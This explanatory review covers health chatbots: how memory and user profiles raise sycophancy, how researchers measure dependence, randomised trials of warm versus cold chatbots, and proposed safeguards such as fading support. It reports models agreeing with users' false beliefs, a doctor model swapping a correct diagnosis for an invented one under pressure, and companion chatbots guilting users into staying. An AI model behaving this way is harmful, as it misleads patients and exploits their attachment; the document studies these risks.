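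Each model answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile that a model condensed from those conversations. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
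| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain much of the difference. Llama also became more sycophantic after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so personal information isn't the only cause. GPT 5.1 didn't agree more when given a profile, though it sided with the user 41% of the time without one.

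In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. They didn't count agreement with a correct claim as sycophancy. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference.

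The profile's effect fell to 3.9 points when 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding questions separated it from the message. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% when the user seemed open to it. This matters in a health chatbot because a person who is sure that a lump is harmless needs to hear that it might not be.

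Training a model to be supportive can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that challenged the user. A small model trained on criteria for 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The effect is small, and the researchers chose these values because they were likely to produce it. But they also cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

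### Remembering the belief and losing the correction

Suppose a woman tells her chatbot in October that antibiotics always clear up her colds. The chatbot explains that colds are viral, that antibiotics don't work on them and that she would have recovered anyway. The software then stores "antibiotics work well for her colds". In December she has another cold and asks whether to start some leftover amoxicillin today or tomorrow. The model now has a note that supports her plan but no record of the correction.

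Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found evidence of this kind of failure. They wrote artificial conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morals, and tested three memory systems with five families of models. Sycophancy was up to 40% higher with a memory system than when the models had the conversation itself. The researchers, who work for the AI company Writer, mainly blame the step that extracts notes, which kept snippets of what users had said and dropped the context that corrected them.

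They report that three simple changes to a memory system substantially reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts. For the woman with the cold, a better note would record that she believes antibiotics help and that the chatbot told her they don't.

A model can also give in to the user within a single conversation. *The Patient Is Always Right* (2026) tested nine models as doctors, with another model playing a patient who kept repeating a belief about the diagnosis. In one example, the patient insisted on "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had made up. The doctor model had ranked the correct diagnosis first, but replaced it with the invented one after a single message. A chatbot with memory might then carry that diagnosis into every later session.

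Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that systems may need to leave out a user's profile when a question calls for factual correction. A health chatbot would still need the medical facts in the profile, such as an ulcer, so it would have to separate them from the user's opinions and self-image.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) shows that even a stored preference about style can lead a chatbot to leave safety information out of later answers to unrelated questions. A man who once asked for shorter replies about football could later be told the dose of a painkiller without being warned about its effects on the stomach.

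## When attachment becomes dependence

There is no agreed threshold between harmless attachment to a health chatbot and dependence that harms a person's life. Researchers mostly use questionnaires, and each kind measures only part of the problem.

### How researchers measure dependence

| Measure | What researchers ask | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | Do people feel sad when contact ends? | Whether the sadness lasts or interferes with anything |
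| Emotional dependence | Do people feel they need the chatbot and suffer without it? | Whether they need its company or its practical help |
| Problematic use | Is their use excessive or compulsive, and does it harm them? | Harm that people don't notice, and good reasons for heavy use |
| Displacement | Do they see less of other people? | Whether the chatbot is the cause |

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured separation distress by asking people every Friday how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". People also feel sad at the end of a holiday, so a high score is worrying only if the sadness lasts or gets in the way of other things.

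*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a broader scale that covers both distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot. In health, needing a chatbot can be reasonable. A man with diabetes who uses one to check the carbohydrates in every meal may truthfully say that he needs it and would be anxious without it, just as he would be without his glucose meter.

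Scales of problematic chatbot use draw on earlier research into phones, the internet and gaming. They can mislead when a clinic has asked a patient to check in twice a day, because frequent use then means only that the patient is following the plan. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* combines signs of compulsive use, such as loss of control and relapse, with signs of one-sided intimacy in a single score. According to the paper, this score is not a diagnosis and can't show how common dependence is.

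Fang and colleagues measured displacement by asking about contact with family and friends. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that includes questions about turning to AI in place of human contact. But a patient may see fewer friends because of chemotherapy, and few people know how they would have spent an evening without the chatbot.

Usage logs can't fill these gaps. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people with similar amounts of use can be using a chatbot for casual enjoyment, for some extra reassurance or as a central way of managing their emotions.

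### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking an activity (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to seek it out or continue). The two usually rise and fall together, but one can be strong when the other is weak. For example, a smoker may go out in the rain for a cigarette he barely enjoys.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether this happens with chatbots. They measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by using the weekly question about sadness. Novelty wears off in good marriages too, so falling enjoyment alone isn't alarming. They therefore also asked whether people felt connected and understood, feelings that should grow as a healthy relationship deepens.

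Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting, because someone can be sad that something is over without wanting to start it again. The researchers had two better measures. They asked people how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future, and at the end they offered everyone a little extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot.

### Five strengths of relationship-seeking

A chatbot shows relationship-seeking behaviour when it invites closeness, such as by claiming to have feelings, talking about itself or seeming personally invested in the user. In a trial that began in spring 2025, Kirk and colleagues varied how much of this behaviour people encountered. They recruited 2,028 adults to match the UK population in age, gender and race. Over four weeks, participants talked to a version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model, for five to ten minutes every weekday. Of the 1,996 who had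 at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session.

The researchers randomly assigned three things for each person:

- how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, at one of five strengths
- whether the conversations were about personal and emotional matters or UK policy
- whether the model had memory, in the form of summaries of the person's earlier conversations and an instruction to use them.

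To set the strength, they used a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations, which it transforms in a series of layers. The researchers used almost 16,000 training examples, each pairing a reply that sought closeness with one that avoided it, to find a list of numbers v that pushes the model towards closeness. During the trial, they added v to the activations at one layer:

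new activations = old activations + λ × v

The five values of λ were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, people got the ordinary model. At −1 the model was cold and formal, and at 1 it was at its most sociable. A written instruction to be friendly or formal would have been simpler, but users can often undo such an instruction by asking the model to behave differently. In the researchers' tests, the steered model barely changed when simulated users asked it to.

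The steering changed the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. On a separate test, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, slightly beyond the range in the trial. People may therefore have been responding partly to flattery.

### Less appeal and more sadness

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had gradually come to find the friendlier versions less engaging and the more formal ones more engaging.

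The table shows the average differences between these two groups. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
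| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

Sadness increased by 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. They were also about to lose a task that paid £12 an hour. Losing that income may have made some of them sadder, but it can't explain the difference between versions because everyone got the same pay.

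Meanwhile, people felt less connected and understood as the weeks went by, and this decline was also faster with the relationship-seeking versions. One would expect the reverse in a deepening friendship. However, the changes were small, and four weeks is a short time to judge any relationship.

Attachment was strongest at a moderate dose, λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people found the chatbot less appealing and became less attached to it, perhaps because a program that gushes about its own life is off-putting. Developers who reduce a chatbot's warmth from extreme to moderate to make it safer could therefore increase attachment. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model was equivalent to λ = 0.28, so many ordinary assistants were fairly close to the strength that produced the most attachment.

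At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye. Their sadness scores averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who just left, so the choice probably reflects more than politeness. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had only one session with the chatbot. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials.

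In the goodbye test, people most often said goodbye to the moderately relationship-seeking versions, but they also did so fairly often with the coldest version, and the average difference between seeking and avoiding versions wasn't significant. Some people may have wanted to see whether the coldest version would say anything nice. About 16% of people felt worse about that version after the goodbye, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others.

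### No improvement in psychosocial health

Immediately after a conversation, people who used relationship-seeking chatbots felt 2.5 points more positive than those who used relationship-avoiding ones, though this benefit shrank over the month.

Kirk and colleagues also gave people standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the four weeks. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a very small average benefit or harm from the warmer manner.

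The main trial can't show whether talking to a chatbot for a month is better than not talking to one, because every participant had a chatbot. In a rough comparison from the parallel trial, people who had discussed emotional matters with a chatbot for a month had about the same emotional health as people who had used it once and had no further contact with it.

Participants who discussed emotional matters ended with worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The difference is tiny, and the policy debates may have done people a little good. Still, talking about feelings every day didn't produce the benefit many users would expect.

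### What memory changed

The researchers had suspected that withholding memory might limit attachment. Participants noticed whether the chatbot had memory. When asked whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, those whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, and the others gave 33.0.

Memory had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health. It slightly improved some measures of the relationship, but most showed no difference. People whose chatbot had memory rated it 3.0 points closer to a friend than a tool, and their ratings of how conscious AI assistants seemed were 4.5 points higher. Relationship-seeking had much larger effects on these two ratings, at 14.5 and 11.0 points respectively.

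Users can also mistake a warm manner for memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions seemed 13.2 points more personalised than the relationship-avoiding ones. If a chatbot says it has been looking forward to talking again, the user may well assume it remembers the last conversation.

These results are hard to reconcile with the large differences that Jo and colleagues observed after CareCall gained memory, though those groups weren't randomised and the outcomes were different. Half the people in the trial were also debating policy, where remembering personal details such as someone's insomnia is of little use. Memory may still affect attachment, but turning it off while letting a chatbot claim to have feelings seems unlikely to prevent much dependence.

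### One extra person in 23

Averages can hide people who react badly, so Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by how their liking and wanting of the chatbot changed. Both increased for 45.2% of participants and decreased for 18.1%. For 13.8%, liking increased while wanting decreased. The remaining 23.0% wanted the chatbot more but liked it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation.

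The odds of this last pattern were 1.28 times as high with relationship-seeking versions as with relationship-avoiding ones. The researchers convert this into a "number needed to harm" of 23, meaning that one additional person would show the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The formula is:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with relationship-seeking − risk with relationship-avoiding)

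An odds ratio gives a difference in risk only if the starting risk is known. Assume that 21% of people with a relationship-avoiding version show the pattern. This base rate is an assumption, chosen to fit the overall figure of 23.0%. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The odds with a relationship-avoiding version are 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266.
2. The odds with a relationship-seeking version are 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340.
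3. Those odds correspond to a risk of 0.340 / 1.340 = 0.254, or 25.4%.
4. The difference in risk is 25.4% − 21% = 4.4 percentage points.
5. The number needed to harm is 1 / 0.044, or about 23.

About 25 in 100 people would show the pattern with the warmer versions, compared with about 21 in 100 with the cooler ones. If the pattern were rarer, the same odds ratio would mean fewer extra cases, with about one for every 76 people at a base rate of 5%.

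The figure is also uncertain. The researchers' one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided 95% confidence interval calculated from that p-value would put the odds ratio between about 1.0 and 1.6. At the assumed base rate, the effect could be anywhere from no extra people to about one extra person in 11.

This pattern is far from what a doctor would call dependence. The researchers classified people by whether their scores rose or fell, regardless of how much. A woman whose liking fell from 70 to 69 while her sadness rose from 20 to 22 would count, even if she never thought about the chatbot again. Sadness rose for more than two thirds of participants, largely because the study was ending, so anyone whose liking also fell was likely to be in this group.

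The comparison between versions is still informative because the researchers assigned the versions at random. The effect was also larger when they compared people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking version with people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one. The odds ratio for that comparison was 1.70, or one extra person in 11. A friendly chatbot for depression is much closer to the first combination than to the second.

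### Heavier use of ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, non-personal or the person's own choice).

People could talk to ChatGPT for as long as they liked. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to almost 28. Those who used it more were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The analysis adjusted for each person's earlier score on the same measure, so the heavier users weren't simply people who had been lonelier from the start.

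This doesn't prove that heavier use caused the problems, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how long people talked. Suppose a man's partner leaves him in the second week. He may spend more time with ChatGPT and also be lonelier by the end of the month, and his score from the start of the study wouldn't reflect the break-up. The chatbot could have made his loneliness worse, eased it or had no effect.

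Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising. The study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, describe the links with heavier use as statistically significant but small. The coefficients they quote are all between −0.06 and 0.06, but the one for emotional dependence was 0.10. Most participants were far from dependent, with an average emotional dependence score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

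In the randomised part of the study, people who used either a neutral or an expressive voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed for the same amount of time, though one might expect the opposite from a more humanlike chatbot. But the voices also led people to use the chatbot for longer, up to 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 for text. Adjusting for time spent may therefore hide part of the voices' effect. Among heavy users, the neutral voice was associated with more problematic use than text.

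The effects of conversation topic were also mixed. Personal conversations were linked to slightly more loneliness but less emotional dependence than conversations on freely chosen topics. Among heavier users, non-personal conversations were linked to more dependence. Someone who asks a chatbot for practical advice all day may come to depend on it without discussing anything personal.

In exploratory analyses, older participants became somewhat more emotionally dependent, as did people who trusted the chatbot more or had used companion chatbots before. Many health chatbots are made for older people and designed to earn their trust, so these links are worth testing properly. The links could easily have other explanations. For example, people may come to trust a chatbot because they depend on it.

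### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The 155 who finished the study chatted or played on more than six days a week on average.

Loneliness and social health didn't differ significantly between the groups, nor did the effect people thought the activity had on their relationships. After one and two weeks, Replika users said more often that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. That could mean the chatbot had made them more sociable, or that it had left them wanting something it couldn't give. By the end of the third week, the difference had disappeared.

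When the researchers followed up four weeks later, only 14 of the 65 Replika users (22%) said they had carried on, compared with 40 of the 65 people who played the word games (62%). Six were still using Replika and 26 were still playing.

This is good evidence that companion chatbots don't make most people who try them dependent. It is weaker evidence about the few who might become dependent. Continued use is also a poor measure of dependence, because plenty of people do a word puzzle every morning but wouldn't mind if the newspaper stopped printing it. Guingrich and Graziano had also asked Replika users not to disclose sensitive or identifiable information, which was sensible for privacy but ruled out some of the conversations through which people get close.

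People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger, mostly good effects on their relationships. They also tended to have wanted company more at the start. But the researchers found no link between seeing Replika as humanlike and scores on their scale of social health, so people may have noticed a change that the scale missed or credited the chatbot with one that hadn't happened. The 31 participants with more signs of psychological vulnerability didn't report larger effects than the other 47, but the groups may have been too small to reveal a real difference.

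Two more experiments found little sign of dependence. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano summarise, people who used chatbots for social and emotional conversations became more attached to them but not more dependent. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* compared friendly conversations with keeping a journal. Feelings of dependence on AI averaged 2.66 after the conversations and 2.61 after the journal, which isn't a significant difference.

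These findings are more compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues than they seem. A trial with around 2,000 people can detect a six-point difference in sadness that a study of 155 could easily miss. Kirk's team compared warm chatbots with cold ones, whereas these experiments mostly compared a chatbot with something else. People may become a little more attached to a warm chatbot than to a cold one and still give it up without much trouble.

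### The dispute over addiction

Some users describe their chatbot use as an addiction. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports on an analysis of 334 Reddit posts and comments, in which people wrote that a chatbot dominated their thoughts or that they had tried to quit and failed. These accounts are evidence that some people struggle, but they can't show how many, because people who use chatbots without trouble have no reason to post about quitting.

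Treuer and Incze (2026) argue in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* that psychiatrists should consider intensive chatbot use within the framework of behavioural addiction, which also covers gambling. They are concerned about people vulnerable to psychosis, because a chatbot may reinforce their false beliefs. The article is a viewpoint that draws on early clinical observations. It gives doctors a reason to ask these patients about chatbots, but the danger it describes could come as much from chatbots agreeing with delusions as from addiction.

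A critical review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* takes the opposing view. As Dolan reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (2026), the review accepts that people can form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots. It concludes that the studies do not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, and that people's involvement spans a wide spectrum.

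"True attachment" is a stricter idea than fondness. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* explains that attachment theory concerns the search for closeness to someone who provides a refuge in distress and a secure base. A toddler who runs to her father when a dog barks, and then goes back to playing, is attached to him in this sense. To find the same thing in chatbot users, researchers would have to observe whether they turn to the chatbot when frightened, calm down and return to their lives, rather than only ask them to rate how connected they feel.

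The evidence for addiction has a similar weakness. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review, found that many studies adopt criteria from behavioural addictions, although addiction to social chatbots is not an official diagnosis. Some people will score highly on a gaming questionnaire reworded to ask about chatbots, but that alone doesn't show that the scores mean the same thing. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users that classed 76% as having light to moderate dependence, a category so broad that it probably includes a lot of ordinary use.

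Most studies also measure everything at a single point in time, so they can't establish whether loneliness leads to heavy use or heavy use leads to loneliness. This is much less of a problem in the trials by Kirk's and Guingrich's teams. Yan's (2026) *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* found 22 relevant empirical studies and rated the evidence as moderate in six and weaker in the other sixteen. Yan selected and rated the studies alone, and doesn't present the review as systematic.

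The sceptics seem right that "addiction" goes beyond the evidence. But a person can be worse off without having a recognised disorder. If a man has given up his walking group so as not to miss a chatbot's call, his doctor can ask about the walking group without deciding what to call the problem. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* similarly makes the useful proposal to look at whether someone can adapt when their relationship with a particular AI has to change. It is an editorial and presents the idea as a hypothesis to test.

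### What carries over to patients

Most participants in these studies were members of the public whom researchers paid to talk to a chatbot. Patients differ from them in ways that could make dependence more or less likely. Someone who is ill, housebound and awake at 3 am has more reason to need company than someone completing a daily task for pay. But a patient who uses a chatbot to learn physiotherapy exercises for a bad knee has a reason to stop once the knee is better.

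Kirk and colleagues also point out that they tested a general assistant used for emotional support, not a chatbot trained for therapy. Their finding that warmth didn't improve psychosocial health therefore doesn't rule out that a course of cognitive behavioural therapy from a chatbot could. People found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the others, and this is probably the finding that carries over best to health chatbots. It fits Laura's trial, in which warmth strengthened the bond but didn't increase exercise.

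There is hardly any direct evidence about dependence on health chatbots. Trials usually measure symptoms and use, and sometimes the working alliance, but a contented patient and a dependent one could both score highly for bond. In Laura's trial, exercise fell most steeply in the warm group once the conversations stopped. Some participants may have come to rely on Laura to keep them exercising, but exercise often falls after a programme ends, and the researchers didn't measure distress.

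A trial could fill much of this gap at little cost. Researchers could ask patients about separation distress and contact with other people before, during and after treatment, then check whether those who had become attached to the chatbot could manage their condition once they no longer had it.

### Asking again whether it is serious

Health chatbots may also encourage dependence that has little to do with affection. Suppose a woman has had palpitations, and her doctor has found nothing wrong with her heart. On Monday evening she feels a flutter and asks a chatbot whether it is dangerous. The chatbot reminds her that her tests were normal, and she relaxes. An hour later she wonders whether she described the flutter properly, so she asks again.

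Each answer relieves her anxiety for a while, and the relief makes her more likely to ask next time. She never finds out that the fear would have faded without an answer. Therapists who treat health anxiety believe this cycle of reassurance-seeking helps keep the anxiety going, and they often ask relatives to stop providing reassurance on demand. Relatives also get tired of the question, and surgeries close in the evening, but a chatbot will answer at any hour, however many times she asks.

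The usual measures of attachment could easily miss her problem. She might not feel sad when a conversation ends, think of the chatbot as a friend, or even like it. In Kirk and colleagues' terms, she could have strong wanting and very little liking from the first day. A scale of problematic use would probably do better, especially if it covered failed attempts to stop. It might be even more useful to measure how often she repeats a question the chatbot has already answered, and how soon her doubt returns.

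The evidence that chatbots make such anxiety worse is thin. The first-person study of ChatGPT during panic attacks can't show how the attacks would have gone without it. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* suggests that chatbots may attract people whose anxiety is greater than friends and family can soothe. In that study, people with more attachment anxiety (insecurity about close relationships) found it easier to deal with chatbots in place of humans. But they didn't use chatbots more often, and insecurity about relationships is different from fear of a heart attack.

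Memory could reduce or increase reassurance-seeking. A chatbot without memory treats the woman's fifth question of the week as her first and answers in full. One with memory could recognise the repetition, but it could also use her test results and her doctor's exact words to reassure her more convincingly, which might bring her back sooner. It also has to check whether each new question is the same as the earlier ones. If she writes on Friday that her heart is fluttering and she has just fainted, she needs urgent medical help, however many times she has asked before.

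## Safeguards against dependence

Each safeguard acts on a different cause of dependence. Making a chatbot less friendly may help someone who has grown too fond of it, but it will do little for someone who keeps asking whether their palpitations are dangerous. Researchers seem to have tested only one safeguard, a less relationship-seeking manner, in a large randomised trial that measured attachment. The participants in that trial were not patients.

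| Safeguard | What it is meant to do | Evidence that it reduces dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Less relationship-seeking manner | Remove invitations to closeness | One large randomised trial |
| Statements that it is a machine | Correct the impression that a person is there | No known trial |
| Breaks and limits | Interrupt long or habitual use | No known trial |
| Fading support | Teach the person to manage without the chatbot | Expert proposal, no known trial |
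| Encouraging human contact | Keep the chatbot from replacing people | Expert proposal, no known trial |
| Referral to a clinician | Get the person treatment | Developers' tests with simulated users, which score the replies |
| Monitoring | Catch problems early | Small studies of warning signs, no known trial of acting on them |

### A less relationship-seeking manner

Some companion chatbots claim to have needs of their own. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one user said her companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. When another user's parents didn't want her to go to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how much the concert meant to her. Users felt responsible for the companion's feelings and under pressure to stay.

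A health chatbot can leave all of this out and still be polite. "Did you get through to the clinic on Monday?" shows that it has kept track, without claiming to have missed the user. Developers can do this through written instructions, further training or the steering that Kirk and colleagues used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a small change of this kind. In conversations about disordered eating, the model was less likely than its predecessor to promise unconditional availability or present itself as a confidant.

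People in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found the warmer versions no more helpful, so making a health chatbot less warm would probably do little to reduce its helpfulness. But attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so a partial reduction could increase attachment. People may also leave a very cold chatbot for a companion app with fewer safeguards.

### Saying that it is a machine

A chatbot can state at the start that it is a program, repeat this at intervals and answer truthfully when someone asks. This matters most in a health service, where a patient may wrongly believe that a nurse is reading the messages. Disclosure is less likely to prevent attachment, because most attached users already know they are talking to a program. Laura was an animated figure with menus of replies, and people still pleaded with the researchers to leave it running.

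A reminder can also come at a bad moment. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of risks in conversations with AI companions, wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", and added that there seemed to be no one else. This person already knows the companion isn't human, so a reminder would add nothing and might well hurt. It would be more useful to explain the chatbot's limits at the start of a session, for example that nobody reads the messages overnight.

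A bill published by the New York State Senate would require companion chatbots to display a conspicuous warning that they can foster dependency. This might make new users more careful, but people tend to stop noticing warnings they see every day.

### Breaks and limits

Breaks are supposed to interrupt use that has become automatic. The chatbot can suggest a pause after a long session, or the software can cap daily minutes or messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take a break after extended use, but gives no figures on whether they do or whether taking a break helps.

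A reminder set for three hours, the interval in California's and New York's laws, would rarely appear. In the study by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. The woman with palpitations could ask about her heart 20 times a day, for a minute each time, and never see a reminder. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people use a chatbot, and whether this changes, may be a better sign of dependence than session length. Participants who considered themselves dependent typically used a chatbot several times a day.

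For her, a delay might work better than a time limit. Therapists who treat health anxiety often ask patients to put off seeking reassurance. The chatbot could first check for new symptoms such as fainting. If there were none, it could suggest that she wait 20 minutes before discussing the question again, and help her get through the wait.

A hard cap is riskier because it could shut out someone having a panic attack, or a person with diabetes who needs to know what to do about a low blood sugar reading. Any limit in a health chatbot should exempt urgent questions.

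### Fading support for a person with anxiety

Fading support means reducing guidance step by step as the person learns to manage without it. Lin and colleagues call this "emancipation" and propose that the chatbot give explanations, hints and templates for decisions, and intervene less as the person becomes more competent. Fading has worked if the person relies on the chatbot less and does at least as well as before.

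They don't set out stages or thresholds. The ones below are invented to show how such a scheme could work, and a clinician would need to adjust them. Suppose a woman has avoided buses since she had a panic attack on one. She has agreed with the chatbot to make four short bus journeys a week, staying on each bus until her fear eases.

| Stage | What the chatbot does | What she does | Check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
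| 1. Guided | Takes her through each step before and during a journey | Follows the steps | Daily |
| 2. Prompted | Asks how she will handle the fear, and gives a hint if she is stuck | Chooses the technique | Three times a week |
| 3. Reviewed | Discusses the journeys afterwards | Plans and makes them by herself | Weekly |
| 4. On request | Helps if she comes back | Manages by herself | Monthly |

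Every week she fills in an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. She moves down to the next, less supportive stage when all of these are true for two weeks running:

- Her score is no higher than when she entered the current stage.
- She made at least three of the four journeys.
- She made at least two of them without opening the chatbot on the bus.
- She wants to move on.

She goes back up a stage if any one of these is true:

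- Her score is at least 4 points higher than when she entered the stage.
- She made fewer than two journeys in each of the past two weeks.
- She asks for more help.

| Week | Stage | Score | Journeys | Without the chatbot | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 0 | Stay |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 2 | Stay, after one good week |
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 2 | Move to stage 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 3 | Stay, after one good week |
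| 7 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | Move to stage 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 13 | 1 | 1 | Return to stage 2, because the score has risen by 5 |
| 11 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 2 | Stay, after one good week |
| 12 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 3 | Move to stage 3 again |

The rules make support easier to regain than to lose, because a week of unnecessary check-ins does less harm than an unnoticed relapse. For the same reason, a week with a missing questionnaire shouldn't count as a good one. A user who mentions suicide or faints needs help from a person, whatever stage they have reached.

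The chatbot should present the return to stage 2 as an ordinary part of recovery. If she asks for more help, it should give her more help with the technique rather than keep reassuring her that a panic attack can't kill her. Lin and colleagues warn that taking away all choice can foster helplessness, so in week 9 the chatbot could offer her two journeys to choose from instead of planning the whole week.

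Bickmore and Picard suggested spacing out Laura's sessions but didn't test the idea, and nobody compared the tapering hospital text messages in Pennsylvania with a constant schedule. A trial could randomly assign people to tapering or constant support and measure their anxiety six months later.

Some features should not fade, such as the weight alert for the woman with heart failure. A company that charges by the month also has a financial reason to keep its customers at stage 2.

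### What less use means

If a user opened the app daily in March but only twice in May, the usage log would look the same whether they had recovered, given up on the chatbot or become too anxious to leave the house.

| What has happened | Anxiety score | Bus journeys | Her reason for using it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Lower, or still low | She makes them, mostly alone | She doesn't need it |
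| Disappointment | Little changed | Little changed | The advice was repetitive or wrong |
| Deterioration | Higher, or missing | She has stopped | She can't face it |

None of these measures is enough by itself. A low score may mean only that she has stopped taking buses and so has nothing to fear, so it should be read alongside her journeys. She may also have switched to asking another chatbot the same questions, so someone should ask her about that.

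Lin and colleagues recommend combining data on behaviour with repeated questions about how competent, trusting and autonomous people feel. For a user who has panic attacks, the most useful question might be how confident she is that she could handle one without the app. The service should ask this by text or phone, not inside the app. If she doesn't answer, the service should treat her condition as unknown.

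### Encouraging human contact

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes that chatbots periodically prompt users to also discuss their concerns with a friend, a relative or a mental health professional, so that they don't confide only in the chatbot. The paper does not test this idea. A specific suggestion, such as offering to help a man write to the sister he mentioned last week, will probably work better than a general one.

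Another approach is a trusted contact, someone named in advance whom the company can reach. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adults would be able to name one. This could help people who can't bring themselves to ask for help, provided they choose the contact themselves and know when the company will contact that person.

Encouraging users to turn to friends or family backfires when they have nobody to call, or when the relative they live with is the problem. Someone who has just admitted to having no friends may take "talk to a friend" as a dismissal. For isolated users, it makes more sense for the chatbot to suggest a place to meet people, such as a Thursday lunch club, and to ask on Friday how it went.

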